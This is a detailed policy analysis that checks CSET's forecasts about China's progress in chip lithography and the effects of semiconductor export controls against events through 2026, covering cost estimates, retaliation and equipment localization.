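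Khan noted that ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and that the technology became viable for mass production ten years later, in 2020. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019, only a year earlier. This ten-year gap is the only reason on CSET's list that includes a number of years, so it probably strongly influenced the forecast of "at least a decade".

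That forecast looks cautious because the ten years cover only the last stage of ASML's work, and in January 2021 no Chinese company had an EUV machine to sell. The AI Futures Project measured 23 years from 1997, when an American-led consortium began commercial development, to TSMC's first 5 nm production in 2020. At the same pace, China would have commercial EUV in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021.

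The group also compared the Chinese prototype of 2025 with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML took another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production, so China would reach it between 2037 and 2039. For immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, the two methods together gave a range of 2032 to 2038. CSET could have made a similar estimate for immersion in 2021.

All of this rests on the history of one company, ASML. China can skip some of ASML's mistakes, such as trying xenon as the material for its light source before settling on tin, which is now known to work. China's government can also pay suppliers to develop parts before there is a commercial case for them. But ASML had money and advice from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and its suppliers included world leaders in optics and lasers. Chinese firms had less than 1% of the market for DUV photoresists, even for the older kinds.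 The base rates are a good starting point, but one case isn't enough to estimate how far a second is likely to differ.

Other arguments based on difficulty are even less useful for predicting dates. De Chant quoted the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that EUV "really is harder than getting to the moon", but the United States landed on the moon only eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal.

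**Misdirected subsidies.** In 2019 Khan blamed central planning for China's poor use of resources, and in 2021 he wrote that the country's chip subsidies had been ineffective for decades. Rhodium Group similarly concluded that investment often went to the companies that could "spin the best yarn". The conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent example, was supposed to be one of China's national champions but defaulted on several major bond issues.

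Past waste is decent evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a decade, because governments can change what they fund. China could raise the small share of funding it gave to equipment and materials without getting any better at choosing companies. Khan also thought the subsidies were large and effective enough to threaten leading American and allied chipmakers. He cited an OECD study of 21 large semiconductor firms, in which state support came to 20–40% of revenue for the Chinese firms and less than 5% for the others.

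He could be right on both counts, because a subsidized fab can buy foreign machines and start selling chips, while a subsidized toolmaker has to invent something. That would make the waste argument most convincing for lithography. He expected other equipment to be easier for China. Even after Chinese firms had made gains elsewhere, analysts at CSET still described lithography as "the critical chokepoint" in its *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*.

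### Would the leading fabs stay in Taiwan and South Korea?

Khan made a separate argument about cost to explain why the most advanced fabs would stay in East Asia, which none of these reasons explains. He wrote that the world market could support "just a handful of state-of-the-art fabs" because of economies of scale, rising fixed costs, intellectual property, and the clustering of skilled people.

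Most of these reasons apply to companies rather than places, because a company that has developed a new node can use it in more than one country. Khan's list of fabs shows Intel at 10 nm in both the United States and Israel. Only clustering ties production to a place. TSMC's engineers and many of its suppliers were in Taiwan, and Khan listed its most advanced fab there, counting planned ones, at 3 nm, while its most advanced fab in China was at 16 nm. His argument is therefore good evidence that two or three companies would continue to dominate advanced chips, but much weaker evidence that they would continue to make them in Taiwan and South Korea.

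Khan also warned that the American share of leading-edge capacity was declining and "could disappear entirely", but he gave no date. The United States had lost two-thirds of its share of all fab capacity since 1990, but that doesn't mean American fabs were closing. If world capacity had quadrupled over that period, for instance, American capacity would have grown by a third. At the leading edge, the forecast depended largely on what Intel's managers would decide. Intel was the only American company still there, it was falling behind, and in July 2020 it had said it might stop making its own chips.

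Khan was fairly careful about whether governments could reverse the trend. He cited an industry analysis by BCG and SIA, which found that fabs cost more to own in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or China. He wrote that incentives "could" close that gap and stop or even reverse the decline. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* makes a more confident claim about export controls, that strict enforcement "would reshore chip factories" to the United States and its allies, though the allies might get all of them.

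The best evidence that subsidies could work was the small 5 nm fab that TSMC planned to build in Arizona after American officials lobbied for it. The plan showed that a leading company would build in the United States if the government pushed hard enough. But the fab would be a node behind the 3 nm fab that Khan listed for Taiwan. Congress had authorized grants for more fabs but had not yet provided the money. Subsidies on that scale could give the United States some advanced production to fall back on in a crisis, while leaving the newest node, and most of the engineers who knew how to run it, in Taiwan.

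## Comparing export controls and estimating their cost

By 2020 Chinese firms could design good AI chips, but CSET expected them to need a decade or more to build EUV machines. Its researchers therefore advised governments to control the machines before the chips. The main argument, which Flynn made in February 2020, was that if the United States refuses to sell China a chip but still sells it the equipment to make chips, Chinese companies have both a reason to make their own version and the means to do it. They can't respond this way if they can't get the equipment.

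His example was the TaihuLight supercomputer. He said that when its builders switched from Intel's processors to Chinese ones, China's processor industry earned hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. He added that the new processors may have been made in a fab that used equipment imported under a US program for approved buyers.

Huawei later became a clearer example. After US rules cut it off from TSMC, it moved production of the Ascend 910 to mainland China and by 2022 was making a slightly better version, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Chinese fabs could take on the work because they already owned imported immersion machines.

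Flynn also implied that equipment controls wouldn't provoke the same response, but his evidence for this was weaker. He noted that the existing controls had not led China to replace much foreign equipment. But officials usually granted licenses for equipment a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese fabs had little need to replace it. Their behavior under those controls is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to stricter ones.

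### The decision tree

In January 2021 Khan turned the argument into a decision tree. Under it, governments should first try to slow the growth of China's fabs. If they can't agree to do that, or it doesn't work, they should try to slow China's chip designers. If either approach works, China will still need foreign chips or chip designs, and governments can deny them to particular users.

| Aim | What to withhold | Who would have to act |
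|---|---|---|
| Slow the fabs | Lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| | Other chipmaking equipment | US, Japan, sometimes others |
| | Photomasks and photoresists | Japan, US, South Korea, Taiwan |
| | Design software tailored to Chinese fabs | US |
| Slow the designers (fallback) | Design software and licensed designs | US, UK |
| | Leading fabs' process data, which Chinese software firms need | US, Taiwan, South Korea |
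| Restrict chips for some users | Finished chips | US, Taiwan, South Korea |
| | Large purchases of cloud computing | Countries with big cloud providers |

Khan doesn't say how much progress by Chinese fabs would mean the controls had failed. This is a practical problem because fabs take years to build, and Chinese designers would keep improving while officials waited to find out.

He made the design controls a fallback because of the risk of piracy and because they would hurt American firms. If Chinese buyers settled for standard chips instead of custom ones, companies would design fewer chips and demand for the software would fall.

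Khan also thought the licensing policy mattered as much as the list of controlled items. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Nearly all American equipment for those chips also works at 14 nm, so the strict rule covered almost nothing. Khan wanted officials to presume denial whenever a Chinese fab applied for controlled equipment, and Congress to check that they did. He thought governments could exempt existing fabs in China owned by firms such as TSMC and SK Hynix, provided the firms obeyed the rules on selling chips.

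### Working with the Netherlands and Japan

A lithography-only policy is the simplest, since Washington would need to persuade only two governments. It would also reduce sales of other equipment, because a fab that can't get lithography machines has no use for the other tools on the production line.

Khan proposed that if the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan should control other equipment instead. He thought Japan was inclined to cooperate. But these controls would probably not last as long, because Chinese toolmakers had better prospects outside lithography.

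Controlling every equipment chokepoint had a diplomatic advantage. The United States would be asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales of machines it doesn't make, and controlling its own firms' tools would show that it had "skin in the game". In an endnote, Khan admits that the American sacrifice is smaller than it looks, because Chinese fabs that lost access to advanced lithography would buy less of the accompanying American equipment anyway.

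Khan suggested a new forum for the supplier countries, since the Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia and agreement there could be slow. If the allies refused to cooperate, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule or join Germany in restricting the parts the two countries supply for EUV machines. He wanted to keep these tools for serious cases because they impose American rules on allied companies, which might respond by removing American technology from their products.

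### Why keep selling chips?

Khan wanted governments to refuse chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human-rights violators and firms that worked with the military, but to let other civilian buyers keep importing them. He also proposed monitoring sales of AI chips.

His reason was that toolmakers could recover lost sales as companies built fabs outside China, while chip companies might not. If a Chinese internet company can't buy an American chip, no new customer replaces it. Khan thought a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" the American chip industry.

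James Lewis of CSIS reached a similar position in *The End of Export Controls*, writing that "the best policy is to export chips to China, but not their production technology". He thought restrictions on most dual-use goods, especially commodities such as chips, harmed the United States. ITIF agreed in 2025, saying it was easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish", but acknowledged that equipment controls impose real costs on toolmakers.

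### The $11.2 billion estimate

Khan estimated those costs in an appendix to his brief. He started with a projection that fabs in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94% of the market. Their average gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods, was 45%. He assumed that they would lose all their sales to China for two years and then recover them elsewhere:

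$13.2 billion × 94% × 45% × 2 years ≈ $11.2 billion

Gross margin is a sensible measure because a company that doesn't build a machine saves the cost of building it but loses the money that would have gone to research, overheads and profit.

The $11.2 billion is for a ban on equipment for every fab in China. Khan scaled it down for narrower bans, using the share of spending that went to each range of nodes.

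| Equipment banned for | Technology this affects | Chinese spending, 2021 | Lost margin | Cost of China's best remaining chips, relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Mostly immersion lithography | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 25 times |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion lithography and new transistor materials | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 13 times |
| 16 nm and below | FinFET transistors | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 5 times |
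| 5 nm and below | EUV lithography | $0 | Minimal | Less than 2 times |

Khan called the 45 nm threshold the boldest option, but on these figures 16 nm looks like the best value. It costs about a seventh as much as the 28 nm threshold and still leaves China with chips that cost five times as much to make and run.

However, one immersion machine can make chips at any node from 45 nm to 7 nm. A government that wants to stop only 16 nm production therefore has to control what the buyer does with the machine. Khan suggested refusing licenses to any fab working at 16 nm or below, or even to any company that owned one. He thought companies were unlikely to divert the machines to other fabs, citing a May 2020 CSIS paper by Lewis. But a fab can also misuse a machine without moving it, by starting to make more advanced chips.

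This has been a problem in practice. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The report criticized the rules for banning sales of advanced immersion machines only to particular Chinese companies. An outright ban on immersion machines would avoid the problem, but it would cost closer to the $8.2 billion in the first row than to the $0.9 billion in the third.

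### Is two years realistic?

Khan got the two years from the time needed to build a new leading-edge fab, which is about three years. He subtracted three months because toolmakers have a backlog of orders to fill, three months because he assumed companies would get that much notice of the controls, and six months because toolmakers ship equipment before a fab is finished.

Recovery could be faster. Upgrading an existing fab takes only 12 to 15 months, so if companies outside China expanded that way, toolmakers might lose less than a year of sales. Chinese fabs might also buy equipment early if they expected the controls.

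It could also be much slower. Three months' notice isn't long to plan a fab that costs billions of dollars, and companies would want to know the controls would last before committing the money. For a ban covering all fabs, each extra year of delay would add $5.6 billion to the cost.

Subsidies are a bigger problem. Khan's calculation explicitly ignores them, though he writes elsewhere in the brief that they lead Chinese fabs to buy extra equipment. Nobody outside China would replace those extra purchases. If 20% of the sales at 28 nm and below happened only because of subsidies, toolmakers would keep losing about $0.6 billion in margin a year after the two years ended. Over the next eight years, that would add around $5 billion to the $6.3 billion estimate, nearly doubling it.

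The estimate also became outdated quickly because the Chinese market grew. Nenni (2025), in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an article about the committee's report, put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at $38 billion in fiscal 2024. Applying Khan's method to that figure gives a loss of about $32 billion from a complete ban, although the two spending figures may not cover exactly the same equipment.

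Khan called his figures "only illustrative", which is fair, but they show that the industry's losses could be serious. His estimate for a complete ban, $5.6 billion a year, is about 60% of the $9.4 billion companies were spending each year on fab equipment research.

He proposed that the US government make up the lost margin with research funding, partly to persuade allies to join. Flynn had estimated that American firms held 47% of the world equipment market and Japanese and Dutch firms another 47%. If those shares held in China, about half the money would go to foreign companies. Congress might not like that, though it could be cheap compared with the Dutch refusing to join.

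### BCG's warning and the effect of acting alone

In March 2020 the Boston Consulting Group had published much larger numbers in *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, a study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association. Varas and Varadarajan (2020) modeled sales of 32 kinds of chips and found that non-American suppliers already existed for more than 70% of Chinese demand.

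If the existing restrictions continued, Varas and Varadarajan expected American chip companies to lose 16% of their revenue within three to five years, and their share of the world market to fall from 48% to 40%. A complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cut their revenue by 37%, or $83 billion a year, and reduce their market share to 30%. With less revenue they would spend less on research, so their products would get worse and they would lose more customers. South Korea would probably take the lead within a few years, and China might eventually overtake it.

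The $83 billion estimate looks high. Chinese customers bought about 23% of the world's $475 billion of chips, or $109 billion. If American firms made their usual 48% of those sales, a complete ban would directly cost them about $52 billion. The other $31 billion would have to come from an unusually high American share in China or from customers lost elsewhere. Losses elsewhere depend on the downward spiral, which is much harder to estimate than current sales.

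Varas and Varadarajan's study and Khan's appendix reach different answers mainly because they analyze different policies. The study covers restrictions on chip exports by the United States alone, while the appendix covers restrictions on equipment exports by three countries acting together. Khan cited the study as a reason not to restrict chips broadly, and Varas and Varadarajan wanted a "targeted and multilateral" approach.

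| | The United States acts alone | The main suppliers act together |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that foreign rivals also make | Rivals take the sales and China loses little | China loses the equipment, and sales recover as fabs elsewhere expand |
| Immersion and EUV machines | American firms have no machines to withhold, so Washington must rely on parts or extraterritorial rules | China has no other supplier |
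| Chips for ordinary buyers | Rivals take many of the sales | China loses the chips, and the suppliers lose a huge market |

Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) describes how Huawei first responded to the Entity List, a unilateral US control, by buying chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The United States then widened the foreign direct product rule, which made the control closer to a joint one, without the allies' agreement.

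Later estimates still depend on this assumption. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) modeled a gradual move to a complete ban in which the United States didn't use the foreign direct product rule, so companies in other countries could take over American sales. ITIF acknowledged that the United States had adopted only a limited set of controls, so its model is a warning about a possible policy rather than a measurement of the current one.

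### Did controls hurt American toolmakers?

The controls the United States adopted from 2022, and the weaker Dutch and Japanese ones that followed in 2023, were somewhere between the two columns. Two CSIS analyses differ on their effects.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) argued that the controls were driving Chinese fabs to replace American equipment with equipment from China, Japan and other countries. They reported that Chinese firms' share of the equipment used in China rose from 21% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. Chinese toolmakers also won 47% of the equipment tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. Some companies told them that Chinese officials required fabs to buy most of their equipment from an approved list of domestic suppliers.

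CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, found that American chip equipment makers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. He put Chinese firms' share of the equipment bought in China at 9.6% in 2023, though he noted another estimate of 15%.

Some of the gap between 40% and 9.6% could arise because one estimate is a share of machines and the other a share of spending, and Chinese equipment is cheaper. But for that to explain the whole gap, the average foreign machine would have to cost about six times as much as the average Chinese one. The estimates probably also cover different purchases. A share of tenders, for instance, leaves out equipment that fabs buy without a tender. Allen's figure is more useful for judging how much revenue foreign firms have lost, because it measures spending.

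Their findings about American sales are easier to reconcile, because China's market was growing so fast that American firms could sell more there while losing market share. Allen attributes much of the growth to stockpiling, with Chinese fabs buying machines before new controls could stop them. But his comparison of sales in China with sales elsewhere can't show whether American firms would have sold even more without the controls. Reinsch and colleagues say they would have, relying mostly on what the companies told them.

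Those companies had an obvious interest in the answer. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, helped pay for the report by Reinsch and colleagues, while RAND funded Allen's. The two teams weren't completely at odds. Reinsch reviewed a draft of Allen's paper, and he and his colleagues called EUV a prime example of an export control that works.

Reinsch and colleagues cite some independent evidence that foreign companies benefited. A 2024 New York Federal Reserve study found that non-American firms selling to Chinese chip companies earned more after the United States restricted those customers. American firms also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover.

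China's share of toolmakers' revenue also changed as one would expect if the rules favored foreign firms. Around 2020 China provided 15% of ASML's revenue, 18% of Tokyo Electron's and 29% of Applied Materials', by Khan's figures. In 2024 the shares were as high as 36%, 44% and 36%, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The Dutch and Japanese companies' shares more than doubled, while the American company's rose by about a quarter. However, stockpiling of immersion machines could explain much of ASML's increase.

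American factories have lost more sales to China than American toolmakers have. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers sold 1.6 times as much equipment to China as the United States exported there directly in 2021, and 3.1 times as much in 2024, because the companies were shipping more from plants abroad. In fiscal 2025 they earned $19 billion in China, while direct shipments from the United States fell to about $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Much of the difference went through Singapore and Malaysia.

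Khan warned that poorly designed controls could push production abroad. He also noted that Applied Materials and Lam Research kept around 90% of their assets in North America, a figure that may have made the risk look smaller than it was. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* later reported that Applied Materials made roughly half of its equipment in Singapore.

The controls have cost some companies money. Applied Materials warned that a broader crackdown could reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million, according to TrendForce. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that Lam Research's revenue grew 28.4% in 2025 while Applied Materials' fell 1.6%. The same government regulates both companies, so export controls can't be the only reason their results differed.

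None of this really tests Khan's estimate, because he assumed that three countries would stop selling equipment for whole ranges of nodes, and governments left much of that trade legal.

### Did controls speed up Chinese toolmakers?

Allen argues that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also points out that the 2022 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts.

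But one of Allen's examples supports the other side. In 2019 the Chinese memory company YMTC began a project to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at that point. It acted because it feared future ones, after seeing what had happened to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen accepts that controls made Chinese companies want domestic equipment more, but says wanting it isn't enough to produce it.

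The effect probably depends on the equipment. According to CSET, China gained market share between 2019 and 2024 in six segments, including etching, deposition and testing, but not in lithography. War on the Rocks also noted that Chinese toolmakers had grown mostly in equipment for older nodes. Controls and the fear of them seem most likely to have helped Chinese firms that already had a nearly adequate product and needed customers. This fits Khan's advice to control only what China can't make, but it also means a control can become counterproductive as Chinese firms improve.

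### Predicted and actual retaliation

Khan thought China might respond to export controls by restricting raw materials, increasing localization efforts, or penalizing foreign companies. He wrote that "drastic action by China is unlikely" against foreign companies, because such penalties would drive supply chains out of China and deprive it of a source of know-how.

He was less definite about minerals. He noted that China had not substantially restricted exports in response to the chip controls since 2019, and discussed rare earths and gallium as the main risks. He pointed out that the world had spare capacity to produce gallium, that most chips use silicon wafers, and that the United States got only half its gallium from China.

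China began using these controls two and a half years later. In July 2023 its commerce ministry announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, the ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

Khan correctly identified gallium as a target, but he called the risk moderate mostly for long-run reasons. Potential supply doesn't help buyers until someone builds the plants to produce it, and he expected costs to rise in the meantime. He also acknowledged that some of the gallium the United States bought elsewhere might have originally come from China. His appendix shows that China provided 59% of American germanium imports and 60% of antimony imports, but he didn't discuss either as a target.

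The rare-earth controls were more serious. In April 2025 China required export licenses for seven rare earths after the United States announced new tariffs. That October it announced rules that, much like the American foreign direct product rule, would also cover some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. License applications would be reviewed case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nm or below. China suspended the October rules the following month, also as part of the truce.

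China has penalized chip companies too. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron. The penalty was significant but much less severe than seizing foreign companies' fabs in China, which Khan had mentioned as an unlikely possibility.

Overall, he foresaw the kinds of retaliation better than their scale. His advice to limit trade barriers to security purposes holds up fairly well. He warned that tariffs and other economic barriers would make retaliation more likely, and the April 2025 rare-earth controls followed tariffs rather than chip controls. But the gallium and germanium ban followed controls on chips and equipment, so taking his advice would not have removed the risk. His cost estimate counts only toolmakers' lost margins, not the losses of companies cut off from Chinese minerals.

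## How the forecasts compare with events through 2026

CSET's ten-year forecast about a competitive lithography industry runs to December 2029, and the one about commercial EUV machines runs to January 2031, so events so far can only show whether they are on course. Other claims covered shorter periods or described China's position at the time, so they are easier to check.

### China's first immersion machines

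Khan's short-term forecast for Chinese lithography was, if anything, too optimistic. In January 2021 Khan wrote that SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine "in the near future", citing an article that expected delivery in 2021 or 2022. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the first system reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025, about three years late. That machine probably wasn't SMEE's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that SMEE's model has never gone into service, and that the machine SMIC began testing in 2025 came from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company founded in 2022.

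In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna in a story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023, belongs to two state-owned shareholders, and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

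Reuters called this mass production, which is too strong a term for five machines. By Tom's Hardware's count, ASML deploys about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, so Aishengna's planned output for 2026 is under 4% of that. Accounts differ on whether Aishengna has delivered the five machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that it had, while The Information's sources expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT in 2026.

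Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts made a similar point. High-volume production depends on yield, speed, reliability over thousands of wafers, and overlay (how precisely each layer lines up with the one below). Making a handful of machines does not demonstrate any of them.

Khan expected China's first immersion machine to run at less than a third of the speed of the leading ones. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm, but Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay, so outsiders cannot yet check the forecast. There is also no public evidence that any Chinese machine had reached 140 wafers an hour by January 1, 2026, the test RAND's forecasters used.

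Many of the machine's critical parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware says supply delays are limiting output to about five machines this year. In March 2021 CSET recommended export controls on this sort of part, including light sources for immersion machines. As long as Aishengna needs Japanese parts, Japan still has a chokepoint further up the supply chain.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret, state-run project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) summarizes the main findings. The team finished the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it has not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

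The prototype uses parts from older ASML machines, and middlemen helped hide who was buying parts secondhand. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and copy them, and those who put one back together receive bonuses. This suggests that the project can't yet make many of the parts itself.

American Affairs, which takes a very favorable view of Chinese toolmakers, considers it highly likely that the team has produced some EUV light, but says industry observers have seen no independent proof. It also reports a much more optimistic scenario, in which a prototype had been complete for almost two years by early 2026 and the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier had spent a year building a production process around it. In the best case, limited numbers of chips below 5 nm would follow in 2027. The scenario rests on unnamed sources, and American Affairs calls it speculative.

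The wait will probably be longer, judging by the published numbers. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A brighter source exposes wafers faster, so brightness has a large effect on cost. A second group's source turns 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, and a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

China would need more than a working EUV scanner. American Affairs points to mask writers, the electron-beam machines that draw circuit patterns on EUV masks. The main suppliers are Intel's IMS and Japan's NuFlare, and no Chinese company is known to sell anything comparable. EUV also requires special photoresists, which Chinese firms have barely started on.

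In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that a one-off Chinese demonstration was possible but a high-volume system within ten years was unlikely. Khan's 2021 EUV forecast was similar and seems to be holding so far, though China had a prototype generating EUV light sooner than many people expected.

### Dating China by ASML's history

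The AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most careful recent forecast in June 2026. They asked when Chinese immersion machines capable of 7 nm and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm would be in large-scale commercial use. Asking about commercial use avoids the main problem with CSET's survey, because a machine that prints a few chips in a laboratory doesn't count.

They dated immersion in the same two ways as EUV: by how long the whole industry had taken, and by matching China's best current machine to an old ASML one. The sums are:

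| Method | How long it took elsewhere | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Whole industry | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Matching machines | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7 nm-capable model (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
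| Matching machines | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The forecasters concluded that estimates should start from the mid-2030s for immersion lithography and the late 2030s for EUV. They said anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong argument.

The whole-industry method is weaker than matching individual machines. It uses SMEE to date China's progress, but SMEE spent two decades failing to build an immersion machine that fabs would use and is no longer the leading company. Matching machines at least starts from an existing machine, but the match is a judgment based on news reports, and changing it by three years shifts the estimate by the same amount.

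The July 2026 news is only slightly at odds with this forecast. The AI Futures Project already expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine in 2027 similar to the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. ASML shipped a 7 nm-capable model six years later, and TSMC was making 7 nm chips with immersion machines three years after that. If Aishengna's machine is as good as the NXT:1950i and arrived in 2026, China would, at the same pace, reach those points in 2032 and 2035, a year earlier than in the table.

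If SMIC were using Aishengna's machines for the critical layers of its 7 nm chips in 2028, the mid-2030s forecast would look far too late. The AI Futures Project says that adoption by Chinese fabs matters much more than announcements about machines.

In September 2026 UBS gave what looks like a much earlier date. Its analysts expected China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, but thought EUV was unlikely within a decade. They based this on patents for light sources and lasers, and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

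That comparison is hard to reconcile with the estimate. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and one suited to 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC was using immersion machines for 7 nm chips in 2018. At that pace, China would reach those last two milestones in 2037 and 2040. Either UBS expects China to move several times faster than ASML did, or it means something easier, such as machines for 28 nm chips. In the second case, UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right. Patents are also an indirect measure, because they show what companies are working on and choose to publish. A company can patent a laser that never runs reliably in a fab.

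UBS's range of two to five years from September 2026 covers 2028 to 2031, and the decade in CSET's oldest forecast, Khan's December 2019 memo, ends in the middle of that period. His broad claim about lithography is therefore more likely to fail than his claim about EUV. Whether it fails may depend on what "competitive" means. A company that sells 28 nm machines to Chinese fabs because those fabs can't freely buy ASML's better ones isn't competing with ASML in the usual sense.

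Other forecasts vary widely. In 2024 ASML's chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

CSET's list of accelerants has held up better than any of the dates. All five have helped China:

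- *Foreign components:* the EUV prototype uses salvaged and secondhand parts, and Aishengna buys from Japan.
- *Subsidies:* the third phase of China's national chip fund has about $47 billion, with lithography among its priorities.
- *Explicit knowledge:* Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times.
- *Tacit know-how:* former ASML engineers worked on the prototype.
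- *Work with fabs:* SMIC is testing Chinese immersion machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive had told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

### Etching, deposition and other equipment

Khan's 2019 memo called lithography the primary chokepoint. It described deposition, etching and process control (the machines that measure and inspect wafers) as "secondary choke-points". The secondary ones have weakened, some more than others.

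In July 2025 CSET recounted the world market for each type of equipment. These are some of its figures for Chinese companies:

| Equipment | Change in Chinese share, 2019–2024 | Chinese share, 2024 | Leader's share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | +9 points | 11% | US, 59% |
| Deposition, all types | +5 or 6 points | 7% | US, 61% |
| Physical vapor deposition | +9 points | 10% | US, 86% |
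| Chemical vapor deposition | +6 points | 7% | US, 78% |
| Removing used photoresist ("dry stripping") | +17 points | 35% | China and Japan, 35% each |
| Testing simple chips | +24 points | 69% | China, 69% |
| Lithography | Close to zero | At most 4% | Netherlands, 79% |

The dry stripping figure is less impressive than it looks, because the market was worth only about $300 million and its biggest supplier is Mattson, an American company that a Beijing investment firm bought in 2016. CSET counts Mattson as Chinese because of its owner, but in 2021 it counted the German-owned software company Mentor as American. The gains in etching and deposition are more significant, because they came mainly from Naura, AMEC and Piotech, which built up their businesses in China.

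Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their shares of the world market understate how much the Chinese market has changed. If China buys two-fifths of the world's etching machines, for instance, 11% of the world market equals more than a quarter of the Chinese market.

A more direct measure is the localization rate, the share of equipment bought in China that comes from Chinese companies. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts it at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% for 2030. Annual growth would therefore slow slightly, from 3.8 percentage points to 3.2. China's semiconductor industry association gives 35% for 2025, which would exceed a government target of 30%. The association has a reason to report success, but the two estimates may also cover different kinds of equipment.

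The association's figures by type are over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography. The lithography figure doesn't contradict CSET's, because it mostly reflects machines for older chips and for packaging. Yole ranks the types in much the same order. It describes substitution as rapid in etching, deposition and wafer polishing, and progress as steady in measurement and inspection. It calls lithography the long-term problem.

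Of Khan's three secondary chokepoints, etching has weakened most, deposition nearly as much, and process control least. Process control wasn't among the six segments where CSET found Chinese gains. The chokepoints have also weakened less for the most demanding tools than on average. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time, Chinese companies still had less than 1% of the market.

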